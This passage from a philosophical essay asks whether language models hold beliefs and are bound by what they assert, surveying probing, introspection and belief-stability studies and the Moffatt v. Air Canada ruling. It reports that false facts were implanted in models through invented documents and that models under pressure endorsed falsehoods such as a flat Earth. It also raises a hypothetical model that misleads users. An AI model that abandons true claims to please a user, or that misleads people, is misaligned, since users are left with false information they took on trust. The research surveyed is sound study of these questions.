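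A probe that passes this test shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a forester can tell a tree's age from its rings, but the tree does nothing with that information. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, for example, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations for one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify which one. When the model's weights were still random, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing. The model had learned nothing at that stage, so it could hardly have been using the information to answer questions.

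Millière and Buckner therefore distinguish an information condition on representation from a use condition. To test the use condition, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes in a way that makes sense. One method is steering, in which they push the activations along the probe's direction, towards "true" or "false", and let the model continue.

The probes that failed Herrmann and Levinstein's test with "not" did worse than chance on those sentences, which is odd, since a probe that had learned nothing should be right about half the time. Friedman and Duede describe later work by Bürger and colleagues that offers an explanation. Models seem to have one direction that tracks truth in general and another that tracks it with the sign reversed for negative sentences. Suppose that a probe trained only on positive sentences adds the two together. With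 made-up numbers, it would give these results:

| Sentence | General direction | Direction that reverses | Total | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | +1 | +2 | +3 | True |
| Lyon is the capital of France. | −1 | −2 | −3 | False |
| Paris is not the capital of France. | −1 | +2 | +1 | True |
| Lyon is not the capital of France. | +1 | −2 | −1 | False |

The probe classifies both positive sentences correctly and both negative ones incorrectly, although the model contains an accurate signal that the probe could have used.

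Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, trained probes on more varied data and applied the four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein had proposed. They tested both a model's activations as a whole and single attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. In large models, the probes were accurate, and those trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. Steering along these directions reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence that the models use this information as well as contain it. Coherence was only moderate. They conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

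*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) links such a signal to whether a model retracts its answer. Models tended to retract answers that their activations marked as incorrect and to stand by those marked as correct, even when the mark was wrong. Steering the activations towards "correct" suppressed retractions, while steering them towards "incorrect" made retractions much more common. In the second case, the model tended first to produce more information it could use to check its answer, such as a person's birthplace. This is stronger evidence of belief than the signal's accuracy alone, because the signal predicts behaviour even when it is mistaken, as a false belief does.

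Slocum and colleagues also tested their implanted facts with ordinary truth probes. The probes classified most of the false facts as true in both the instructed and the document-trained models, so they did not show that only the document-trained models would keep affirming them when challenged. This supports Friedman and Duede's warning that probes alone cannot distinguish belief from acceptance.

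In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and searched for any direction in the model's activations that would expose the false ones. They found one that exposed most of them, but not the most plausible false facts implanted through documents. Even where the search succeeded, it did not show that the model disbelieved the fact, because the search may have picked up traces of the invented documents' wording, which expressed surprise more often than ordinary web text does.

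### Right answers that the model does not give

A model's activations might distinguish true answers from false ones even when the model answers wrongly. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues call this hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* (2025). They asked three models, each with seven to nine billion weights, roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a particular book or which company made a particular vehicle. They collected 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the right answer if it was missing.

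To measure knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often a method of scoring put the right answer higher:

*K* = correctly ordered pairs ÷ all pairs

They compared a probe with several measures based on the model's output. One was how likely the model was to produce the answer. Another was how likely it was to reply "True" when someone asked whether the answer was correct. One question was which company produced the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The model Gemma 2 9B gave these results:

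| Answer | Likelihood of producing it | Likelihood of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model never answered "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer first. Across the three models, *K* was on average 40 per cent higher for the probe than for the best output-based measure, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For about 7 per cent of questions, the model never gave a right answer and was very unlikely to, but the probe still ranked the right answer above every wrong one.

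The information must have come from the model, not from the probe. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, and a list of weights for adding up activations is too small to store facts about the history of bus manufacture.

It is less clear whether this amounts to knowledge or belief. *K* records only the order of the answers, and the probe gave "Volvo" a score of just 0.080. That was higher than the scores for the BMW answers, but a person who thought an answer had an 8 per cent chance of being right would not believe it. Gekhman and colleagues also did not show that the models used this information in anything they wrote. The information may be more like the contents of the early visual system, which the brain represents but nobody believes.

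Some of the gap is easier to interpret. The models were consistently better at judging whether an answer was right than at producing it. They resemble the man who cannot recall Konstantin's name but would pick it out of a list. A model that endorses a suggested answer has at least one of the ordinary dispositions of belief.

### What models can report about themselves

People can often describe their own tendencies without watching themselves act. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as making risky choices, using examples that never described the behaviour. When asked about it directly, the models could describe the tendency they had acquired (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*).

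A model trained to take risks could describe itself accurately without drawing on any knowledge of its choices, because the training might have made it both choose and talk like someone who enjoys risk. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tested whether the choices and the descriptions have a common source inside the model. It found that faithful descriptions appeared much later in training than the behaviour itself, along with several signs that the two then depended on a shared cause. Before its descriptions become faithful, such a model is a little like Tomas, who stopped ordering stock while still telling himself that business was fine.

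*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results on whether a model has better access to its own states than an observer has. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so more accurately than a second model that had learned from records of the first. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

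The AI company Anthropic published the best-known experiments on this question in 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the method concept injection. Lindsey recorded the activations that a word such as "dust" produced, subtracted the average activations for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model beforehand that such "thoughts" might occur, and asked whether it detected one.

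When Lindsey chose the best strength and place for the injection, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injected thought and named it correctly on about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before using the word, because it could otherwise have inferred the thought from its own output, for example by noticing that it kept mentioning dust. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported one. In one failed trial, where the injected word was "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

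In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model said it had been an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the activations for "bread" beforehand, the model accepted the word as intended. So the model seems to have used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to say the word, though in this case the injected activations led it to the wrong answer.

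Lederman and Mahowald repeated the main experiment on two large models with public weights, using 821 words. At the best places for an injection, Qwen detected the injection in 54 per cent of its coherent answers, and Llama in 32 per cent. But neither named the injected word more than 14 per cent of the time. About three quarters of the wrong words Qwen named were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that they then guess.

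They also checked whether injections simply make a model say yes. In one setting where Qwen was good at noticing injected thoughts, it also claimed 29 per cent of the time that it could feel it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to agree does not explain the whole result, though it does make a bare "yes" weak evidence.

Rubin and colleagues asked a model which of nine sentences they had altered, instead of asking it yes-or-no questions. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a probe could identify the sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than guessing. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. Its score fell to 37.7 per cent when they made the alteration a few layers later, so the ability depended heavily on the set-up. They argue that the alteration leaves such an obvious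 trace that a model might learn to report it without being able to inspect its own workings more generally.

Other models contain such information but do not report it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of several models and compared their reports with those from sham trials, in which nothing was altered. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence differed slightly between real and sham trials. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly found that models that usually denied an injection still gave a higher probability to reporting one when it had occurred. Training can bring out more of the ability. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa used a small amount of extra training to raise detection to as much as 95.5 per cent, and correct naming to 71.2 per cent for words not used in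 that training.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports Lindsey's interpretation. It found that changes inside a model caused changes in its reports, and that the model processed information about its state before answering. Together, these experiments make it hard to deny that some models can detect some of their internal states, but they do not show that models can usually explain why they gave an answer.

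Experiments on introspection do not bear very directly on belief. To find out whether she believes it is raining, a person normally thinks about the weather, not about her own mind. Similarly, a model can avow that Paris is the capital of France just by answering a question about France. A model that is poor at introspection could still have many beliefs, like the toddler looking for her ball.

### Beliefs under pressure

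A model might answer correctly and still abandon the answer as soon as someone objects. Sokol and colleagues tested five claims that people rarely reconsider: the Earth is round, astronauts landed on the Moon, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. They put 20 challenges to each model in a single conversation and repeated the conversation five times. None of the challenges gave evidence against the claim. Some appealed to friendship and trust. Others persuaded the model that its convictions were only statistical products of its training, then asked how it could be sure of anything.

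Sokol and colleagues tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, in February 2026. Under pressure, every model at some point endorsed a falsehood or suspended judgement. The newer models often resisted appeals to friendship but did not resist all of the philosophical arguments. GPT-4o, one of the older models, agreed that the Earth was flat and described a sun that circled overhead like a lamp.

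No model kept its belief while admitting that the argument was hard to answer, which is what most people would probably do. Most people cannot refute Zeno's arguments against motion, for example, but still believe that things move. Sokol and colleagues did not put people through the same conversations, however, so the comparison with people is only a prediction.

Their way of counting also makes the models look less stable than they may be. They counted a turn as a failure if the model agreed with the false claim in at least one of the five runs, and some models went back to the true answer later in the conversation. The transcripts cannot show whether a model had changed its belief or was playing along, even though the researchers told it not to treat the claim as hypothetical. They suggest using probes to see what happens inside a model when it agrees.

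Slocum and colleagues' document-trained model defended a false baking temperature for four turns, while models tested by Sokol and colleagues gave up the correct view of the Earth's shape. We cannot conclude from this that implanted beliefs are more secure than ordinary ones, because the two studies tested different models, counted failures differently and challenged the models in different ways. Slocum and colleagues had their challenger point out contradictions and argue about the facts, whereas Sokol and colleagues relied on social pressure and general scepticism for up to 20 turns.

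*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* offers a more precise measure. To test a belief, it supposes true, one at a time, every claim that the model does not disbelieve, and calculates how often the tested belief still counts as a belief. If a belief about where a city is survived 180 of 200 such suppositions, its stability would be 0.9. The paper tested 12 models on cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Among beliefs that the models held with similar confidence, the less stable ones changed more when repeatedly challenged in 83.3 per cent of the combinations of model and subject.

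### What the evidence supports for each notion of belief

The experiments support some notions of belief much better than others, and the answer often depends on which fact we ask about.

| Notion | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| A stored representation that the model uses | Good evidence in large models, from steering as well as probes. It is less clear that the representations are fully coherent. |
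| The behavioural dispositions of belief | Good evidence for plausible facts that the model has met in varied texts. For a claim like the false law of gravity, an in-between verdict fits better. |
| Implicit belief in what plainly follows | Mixed. Some facts affect distant topics, but a model may fail to reverse a fact it has learned in one direction only. |
| Belief that the model does not avow | Good evidence of unexpressed information, but little evidence yet that it guides the model as a belief would. |
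| Awareness of its own states | Some models can detect changes to their activations. They are much less reliable at identifying what changed. |
| Core belief that survives pressure without evidence | Not shown in the models tested up to February 2026. |
| Conscious belief | None of these experiments tests for it. |

Smithies could accept every result in the table and still deny that the models believe anything, since he thinks belief requires a disposition to judge consciously. A traditional dispositionalist would say that a model already has a belief about a country's capital if it names the right city, uses that answer in planning a journey and keeps to it when somebody offers a bad argument.

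## Can a machine be bound by what it says?

A language model that says Paris is the capital of France, and sticks to this when someone objects, behaves much like a committed speaker. People can keep score of what the model says, as Karl did with what Ines told him about the soup. Whether the model is itself bound by its claims, and so has something to defend or take back, is a separate question.

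People can judge whether a source is consistent without treating it as bound by what it says. Travellers who notice that page 40 of a guidebook contradicts page 12 stop trusting the book. But nobody thinks the book owes them an explanation, though its author may owe them one.

### Keeping track of a model's claims

People already hold models to what they say, and with good reason. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, points out that users draw inferences from a model's answers, rule out what conflicts with them, and ask for corrections. For example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user says she meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes that town's replica Eiffel Tower, which has a cowboy hat on top. Leighton calls such outputs "commitment-apt", meaning that they can work as commitments in a discussion even if the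 model has not committed itself to anything.

Scorekeeping may be useful even if a model's words mean nothing. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the words are meaningless, but that people can still learn from them by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model replies that a bat can. The user does best to take "bat" to mean the animal, because a sentence about flying cricket bats would be false and teach her nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she supplies "ersatz meaning". She could keep score in the same way, by pretending that the model's replies are a competent speaker's commitments.

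### The argument for machine commitment

The case for saying that some models are bound by their claims runs as follows:

1. Being committed to a claim is a status, like owing money, and not an experience.
2. A speaker has this status if it can give reasons for its claims, answer challenges, and withdraw or repair what it has said.
3. Some language models can do these things.
4. Some language models are therefore committed to what they say.

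The comparison with debt is good, but only some things can owe money. A company can owe money even though it has no experiences. A parking machine that displays "change due: £2" does not owe anyone £2, although its operator does. So a lack of experiences would not stop a language model from being bound by what it says, but the argument still has to show that language models are more like the company than the parking machine.

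Models can produce reasons and retractions. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad asks whether this amounts to playing Brandom's game. His test case is Claude Sonnet's answer to a question about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Playing Brandom's game takes more than writing a paragraph that begins with "because". A speaker who gives a reason can lose entitlement to it, and she is also bound by what she says when she repairs or withdraws a claim.

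Many retractions by earlier models did not meet this standard. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, recalls that GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 is 7 if a user insisted, whereas GPT-4 kept to 6. Some image generators, when asked for a room with no elephant, included one, apologised, and included one again in the next picture. A speaker who withdraws any claim that meets an objection is not answering challenges, and an apology does not repair a mistake that the speaker goes on to repeat. Newer models do better on both counts, so it is fair to say that some of them can do what the argument requires, at least on some subjects.

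Most critics of machine commitment reject the remaining claim, that these abilities are enough. The claim is easier to assess after looking at what happens to a retraction.

### A retraction that does not last

One Monday morning, Yusuf asks a model whether the Harbour Museum opens on Mondays. The model says it does and suggests he go today. Yusuf finds the door locked and tells the model that, according to a notice on the door, the museum is closed on Mondays. The model replies that its information must be out of date, withdraws its suggestion, and offers to help him plan a visit on Tuesday. That evening, Yusuf opens a new conversation to plan an outing with friends and asks the same question. The model again tells him that the museum opens on Mondays.

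Yusuf trusts the model about opening hours to begin with, so he scores it like this:

| Claim | After the first answer | After Yusuf reports the notice | After the retraction | In the new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opens on Mondays. | Committed and entitled | Committed, not entitled | Neither | Committed, but is it entitled? |
| The museum will be open next Monday. | Committed and entitled | Committed, not entitled | Neither | Committed, but is it entitled? |
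| The museum closes on Mondays. | Neither | Neither | Committed and entitled | Neither |

In the morning, the model gave up the claim for a good reason, along with the advice that depended on it, which is all a scorekeeper could ask. By the evening, the retraction had no effect. The model's weights had not changed, so it was as likely as before to say that the museum opens on Mondays. Leighton concludes from cases like this that a model which accepts a correction has not really revised anything.

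How Yusuf fills in the last column depends on who he thinks he is talking to. If the trained network is the speaker in both conversations, it has contradicted its own retraction and is not entitled to the claim. It was probably also telling other people that the museum opened on Mondays while it was conceding to Yusuf that it did not. If each conversation has a separate speaker, nobody has contradicted themselves, and the evening's speaker is as entitled to the claim as the morning's was at first. But Yusuf can then hold the morning's speaker to its retraction only by reopening that conversation.

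Suppose a man with severe amnesia tells Yusuf that the museum opens on Mondays, accepts his correction, and says the same thing again an hour later. He surely asserted it both times, and his retraction was sincere. His forgetting does not show that he was never committed to what he said, so the model's lapse does not show that the model was never committed either. A commitment can be brief, just as Price's toast is good to eat for only an hour.

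But commitments are useful largely because they last. When Owen showed Leila the minutes of the council meeting, she could withdraw her claim about the footbridge permanently. If Yusuf pastes the morning's transcript into the new conversation, the model will probably withdraw its claim again, but he would have to paste it into every later conversation too. So a model of this kind is bound by what it says only within a conversation, if it is bound at all.

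### What memory changes

Some systems save notes from one conversation and consult them in the next. If the model had saved a note that the museum closes on Mondays, its retraction would still have held in the evening, at least in conversations with Yusuf.

Leighton does not think that a store of notes would make the retraction the model's own, because it only gives the model more text to respond to. To take responsibility for its claims, a system would have to recognise its earlier reasoning as its own, treat that reasoning as a constraint on what it says later, and deal with any conflict by defending, revising or retracting something. Leighton says that current systems do not do this. A model may reason that an action is right and, after a reset, that it is wrong, and nothing pushes it to reconcile the two conclusions.

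These are good conditions, but a system with memory might meet them. An agent that spends three weeks organising a school trip might tell thirty parents that the museum opens on Mondays, and then learn that it doesn't. It could then search its log for everyone it told, send each of them a correction, move the coach booking to Tuesday, and stop relying on the website that gave the wrong information. Leighton could reply that this is still only text leading to more text. But if no behaviour could show that a system treats its earlier claims as binding, it is unclear how Leighton can tell that current systems don't. Leighton sometimes describes the gap as a conceptual one that better training could not close, and elsewhere makes the more limited claim that present designs fall short, which fits the conditions better.

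Long-running agents also raise a new problem about who holds the commitment. Suppose the school's supplier replaces the underlying model in the second week, and the new model carries on from the same log. If the new model corrects what the old one told the parents, it is acting like a clerk who takes over a colleague's files. The clerk has to honour what her colleague told people because the office told them, even though she didn't say it herself.

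### Testing for commitment

Fleig-Goldstein wants a test for commitment that does not require knowing what a system believes or whether it is conscious. The test starts from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's view that being committed to a norm takes more than a disposition to follow it. Committed people are prepared to criticise themselves, or accept criticism, when they fall short, and to try to do better.

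The proposed test for commitment is to make a goal harder or easier to achieve and see whether the system adapts. A system passes if it keeps doing as well as its new circumstances allow, changing its methods if needed. Fleig-Goldstein calls this ability "meta-reflection" and argues that it is necessary and sufficient for having a commitment.

Commitments tested in this way come in degrees. One vegan will eat meat if a restaurant serves nothing else, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third not even then. If *B*(*x*) is the set of conditions under which *x* gives way, then

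*a* is more strongly committed than *b* if *B*(*a*) is a proper subset of *B*(*b*)

which means that everything that defeats *a* also defeats *b*, and something else defeats *b* as well. Some pairs cannot be ranked. If one person eats meat only out of politeness and another only when there is no alternative, neither set contains the other.

One way to make a task harder for a language model is to send it a misleading message. GPT-4 kept giving the right sum when a user told it that the answer was 7, so Fleig-Goldstein credits it with a real but limited commitment to norms of reasoning. We could test Yusuf's model similarly, by insisting on the wrong opening hours or disabling its search tool. This would measure its commitment to getting facts right, not to the claim about the museum. But the two are connected, since a speaker committed to getting facts right will withdraw a claim once the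 evidence counts against it.

The test may be too easy to pass. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster would be committed to making toast if it kept working when unplugged and ordered more bread when the bread ran out. Even a stream that flows round obstacles might have a weak commitment to running downhill. This seems to confuse persistence with being bound. No one could fairly complain to a stream for drying up, but the parents could fairly complain if the agent never corrected what it told them.

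Fleig-Goldstein thinks that whether a committed system is responsible for what it does depends on why it fails. Some failures are excusable, such as a driver missing a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously. Some are blameworthy but forgivable, and others show that the driver should not have a licence. The most important consideration is whether the agent could reasonably improve. Yusuf's model only partly meets this standard. It corrected itself as soon as he told it about the notice, but nothing he said could improve its answer to the next person, and we would not let a receptionist with that limitation answer the museum's telephone.

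### Meaning and intention

If a model's words have no meaning, it has not made any claim that could bind it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the words have no meaning, starting from how speakers' intentions settle what ambiguous words mean. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means a cricket bat. Her statement still seems false, because she meant the animal.

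The intention need not be conscious, as long as Sita's concept of the animal, and not of the cricket bat, led her to speak. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even implicit intentions. Before a model processes a text, software divides the text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The letters b-a-t get the same number whichever bat the writer had in mind. Since the model learns only to predict the next piece, Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it has at most implicit beliefs about which pieces go together.

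This is right about the numbers, but a model's activations also depend on the surrounding words, so "bat" has different activations in a sentence about caves than in a sentence about cricket. The different activations can lead to different answers about what bats eat. This is at least similar to the difference between Sita's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that we could interpret any set of activations in many ways, but Kripke's sceptic could say the same about neurons.

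Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that words can get their meaning from the community that uses them. In a case that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from Mandelkern and Linzen, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She knows nothing else about Peano. When she repeats the claim, she is wrong, because Gödel proved it, but she is still talking about Peano. A model trained on the writings of people who refer to Peano might refer to him too.

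Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not think a model can have such an intention, but a model can keep track of the difference between the two uses. If a user mentions that her aardvark is called Napoleon, the model can discuss the animal's diet without mentioning Waterloo, and go back to the emperor when she asks about French history.

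Leighton objects more generally that critics often build one theory of meaning into the definition of speaking. A judge can pass sentence because of her office and the practice of the court, whatever her private intentions. Brandom's followers would explain what words mean by the commitments speakers undertake in using them, so they have no reason to accept that a model must have the right intentions before anyone can ask what it is committed to.

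### Whether a model acts

Asserting something is also an action. On a view with roots in Kant, an agent must have goals of its own, as even a bacterium does in working to keep itself alive. An artefact such as a watch has only the purposes its makers give it. If a model gives hopeless advice about hunting deer, a defender of this view would say that it has malfunctioned, since it makes no sense to ask whether it was trying to protect the deer.

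It can make sense to ask whether a machine is misleading us. Suppose a model gives good advice about hunting rabbits, and gives bad advice about hunting deer only after reading that the local herd is nearly extinct. An ordinary fault would explain this poorly, and we would want to know whether the model was misleading us. One could object that even this goal came from the model's training. But companies can commit themselves, although they get their purposes from their founders and don't keep themselves alive as bacteria do.

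Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that speech acts require an understanding of other minds, which models lack because they cannot learn causal relations. The claim that models cannot learn causal relations is hard to maintain for agents that find faults in software by changing one thing and seeing what happens.

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that a model's design prevents it from being the author of what it says. The model often picks the next word at random from the likely ones, so the same question may get different answers, but the model has not chosen between them. A person who makes a promise can later recognise it as hers and see whether she has kept it, whereas a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding.

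Keshet is right that randomness does not make anyone an author, but it does not prevent authorship either. A system can also avoid randomness by always picking the likeliest word. So the argument depends on Keshet's further claim that statistical patterns, not reasons, govern a model's output. But both could govern it. Leila closed the bridge because the beams were rotten, even though a description of her brain would not mention reasons. To find out whether a model responds to reasons, we have to vary the reasons and see what it does, as Yusuf did when he mentioned the notice.

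Keshet is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which requires more than commitment to a claim. A six-year-old who says there is no cake left has to take it back when her brother finds some, but nobody would hold her fully responsible for misleading him.

### Assertion and its imitation

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, accepts Brandom's account of language and denies that models are speakers. Children learn to talk among people who treat what they say as right or wrong and expect them to answer for it, whereas developers adjust a model until its output fits statistical patterns. People who rate a model's answers are also tuning it, and do not regard it as having undertaken a commitment. Sambrotta concludes that models conform to rules of inference without following them, and calls their outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form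 of assertions but are produced by something that cannot undertake a commitment.

Sambrotta also rejects the suggestion that models make "proto-assertions", as toddlers do, because toddlers partly grasp the norms of inference, while models respond only to statistical norms. Sambrotta finds an account based on make-believe more promising. On this account, users treat a model's output as if a responsible speaker had produced it, much as children treat a cardboard box as a ship.

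The difference in training is real, but it concerns how models came to talk as they do. If someone had assembled an exact duplicate of Ines yesterday, nobody would ever have corrected the duplicate's speech, but she could still tell Karl that the soup was vegetarian and take it back when he objected. Also, users do treat a model's claims as right or wrong, and expect it to respond to their objections. If communities create commitments by how they treat one another, as Brandom thinks, this might be enough to make the model a speaker. Sambrotta can reply that treating something as a speaker does not make it one, just as children don't turn a box into a ship by pretending it is one. But then whether the model is a speaker has to depend on something about the model itself, and its ability to respond to challenges is an obvious candidate.

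Ryan Simonelli, whom Sambrotta cites, draws a more favourable conclusion from a similar starting point. Brandom distinguishes sentience, animals' awareness of their surroundings, from sapience, the grasp of concepts through their inferential connections. Simonelli argues that language models could have sapience without sentience. If grasping a concept consists in mastering its role in inference, it is hard to see why that should require feeling anything. Sambrotta answers that models lack not only sentience but also the capacity to hold commitments and entitlements, though whether they lack that capacity is the point in dispute.

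In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues on moral grounds that language models are not cooperative speakers and cannot make assertions. In the best kind of conversation, speakers care about getting things right for each other, which is a form of respect. Anyone who receives such respect in a joint activity ought to return it, since failing to do so would take advantage of the other person. If language models respected us in this way, we would therefore owe them respect too. Almotahari thinks we owe them no such respect, and infers that they do not respect us in this way.

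Some would reply that an airport announcement informs passengers equally well whether a person or a computer makes it. Almotahari answers that the computer may inform them only as a reliable clock does, as something they can learn from, without giving its word. This may well be true of announcements. But a ticket clerk who cares nothing for the passengers can still give them her word about when the train leaves, and they can hold her to it. So even if Almotahari is right about the best kind of conversation, a speaker can be committed to a claim without respecting her listener.

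The philosopher Pete Wolfendale denies that current models have beliefs or intentions but thinks that their outputs have meaning, according to a summary of his views titled *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*. People can talk about black holes without having observed one because they rely on experts, and models may likewise pick up meaning from the language they are trained on. He compares their outputs to rumours. A rumour may not belong to anyone in particular, but it can be false, and people can question it and try to trace its source.

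This describes an unprompted sentence from a model quite well, but it describes a conversation less accurately, because a user can ask a model, unlike a rumour, what its claim is based on. Wolfendale thinks that people, unlike current models, can be asked for their reasons and brought to change their views. Yusuf seemed to change the model's view about the museum on Monday morning, but by the evening it was repeating the rumour.

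### Who answers for a chatbot's claims

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and then applied. The airline refused because another page of its website said passengers could not claim the reduction after travelling.

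In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had denied liability for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

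The airline had given no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need any. Nor did it matter whether any employee had believed what the chatbot said. A company can commit itself through a clerk, a printed notice or a machine. Sambrotta doubts that chatbots usually speak on anyone's behalf, because often no definite person or organisation is responsible for what they say. In this case the airline was responsible, because it had put the chatbot on its website to tell customers about its fares.

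This shows that customers can hold a company to its chatbot's claims even if the chatbot itself is committed to nothing. It does not show that a machine can never be bound by its own words. If an airport clerk had given Moffatt the same advice, the clerk would have made a claim of her own and the airline would still have been liable. So a company could not escape responsibility by proving that its chatbot was a genuine speaker.

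Companies can, however, limit what they vouch for. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after a journalist received a false statement from ChatGPT that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and because the journalist had not believed the statement.

Leighton holds developers responsible for how they train a model and whether they disclose its known faults, the organisations that deploy it for where they use it, and users for how far they rely on it. If the Harbour Museum's own chatbot had told Yusuf to come on a Monday, he could have complained to the museum. But if a general-purpose assistant had given him the same advice with a warning to check it, and he had passed it on to his friends as fact, they could have complained to him.
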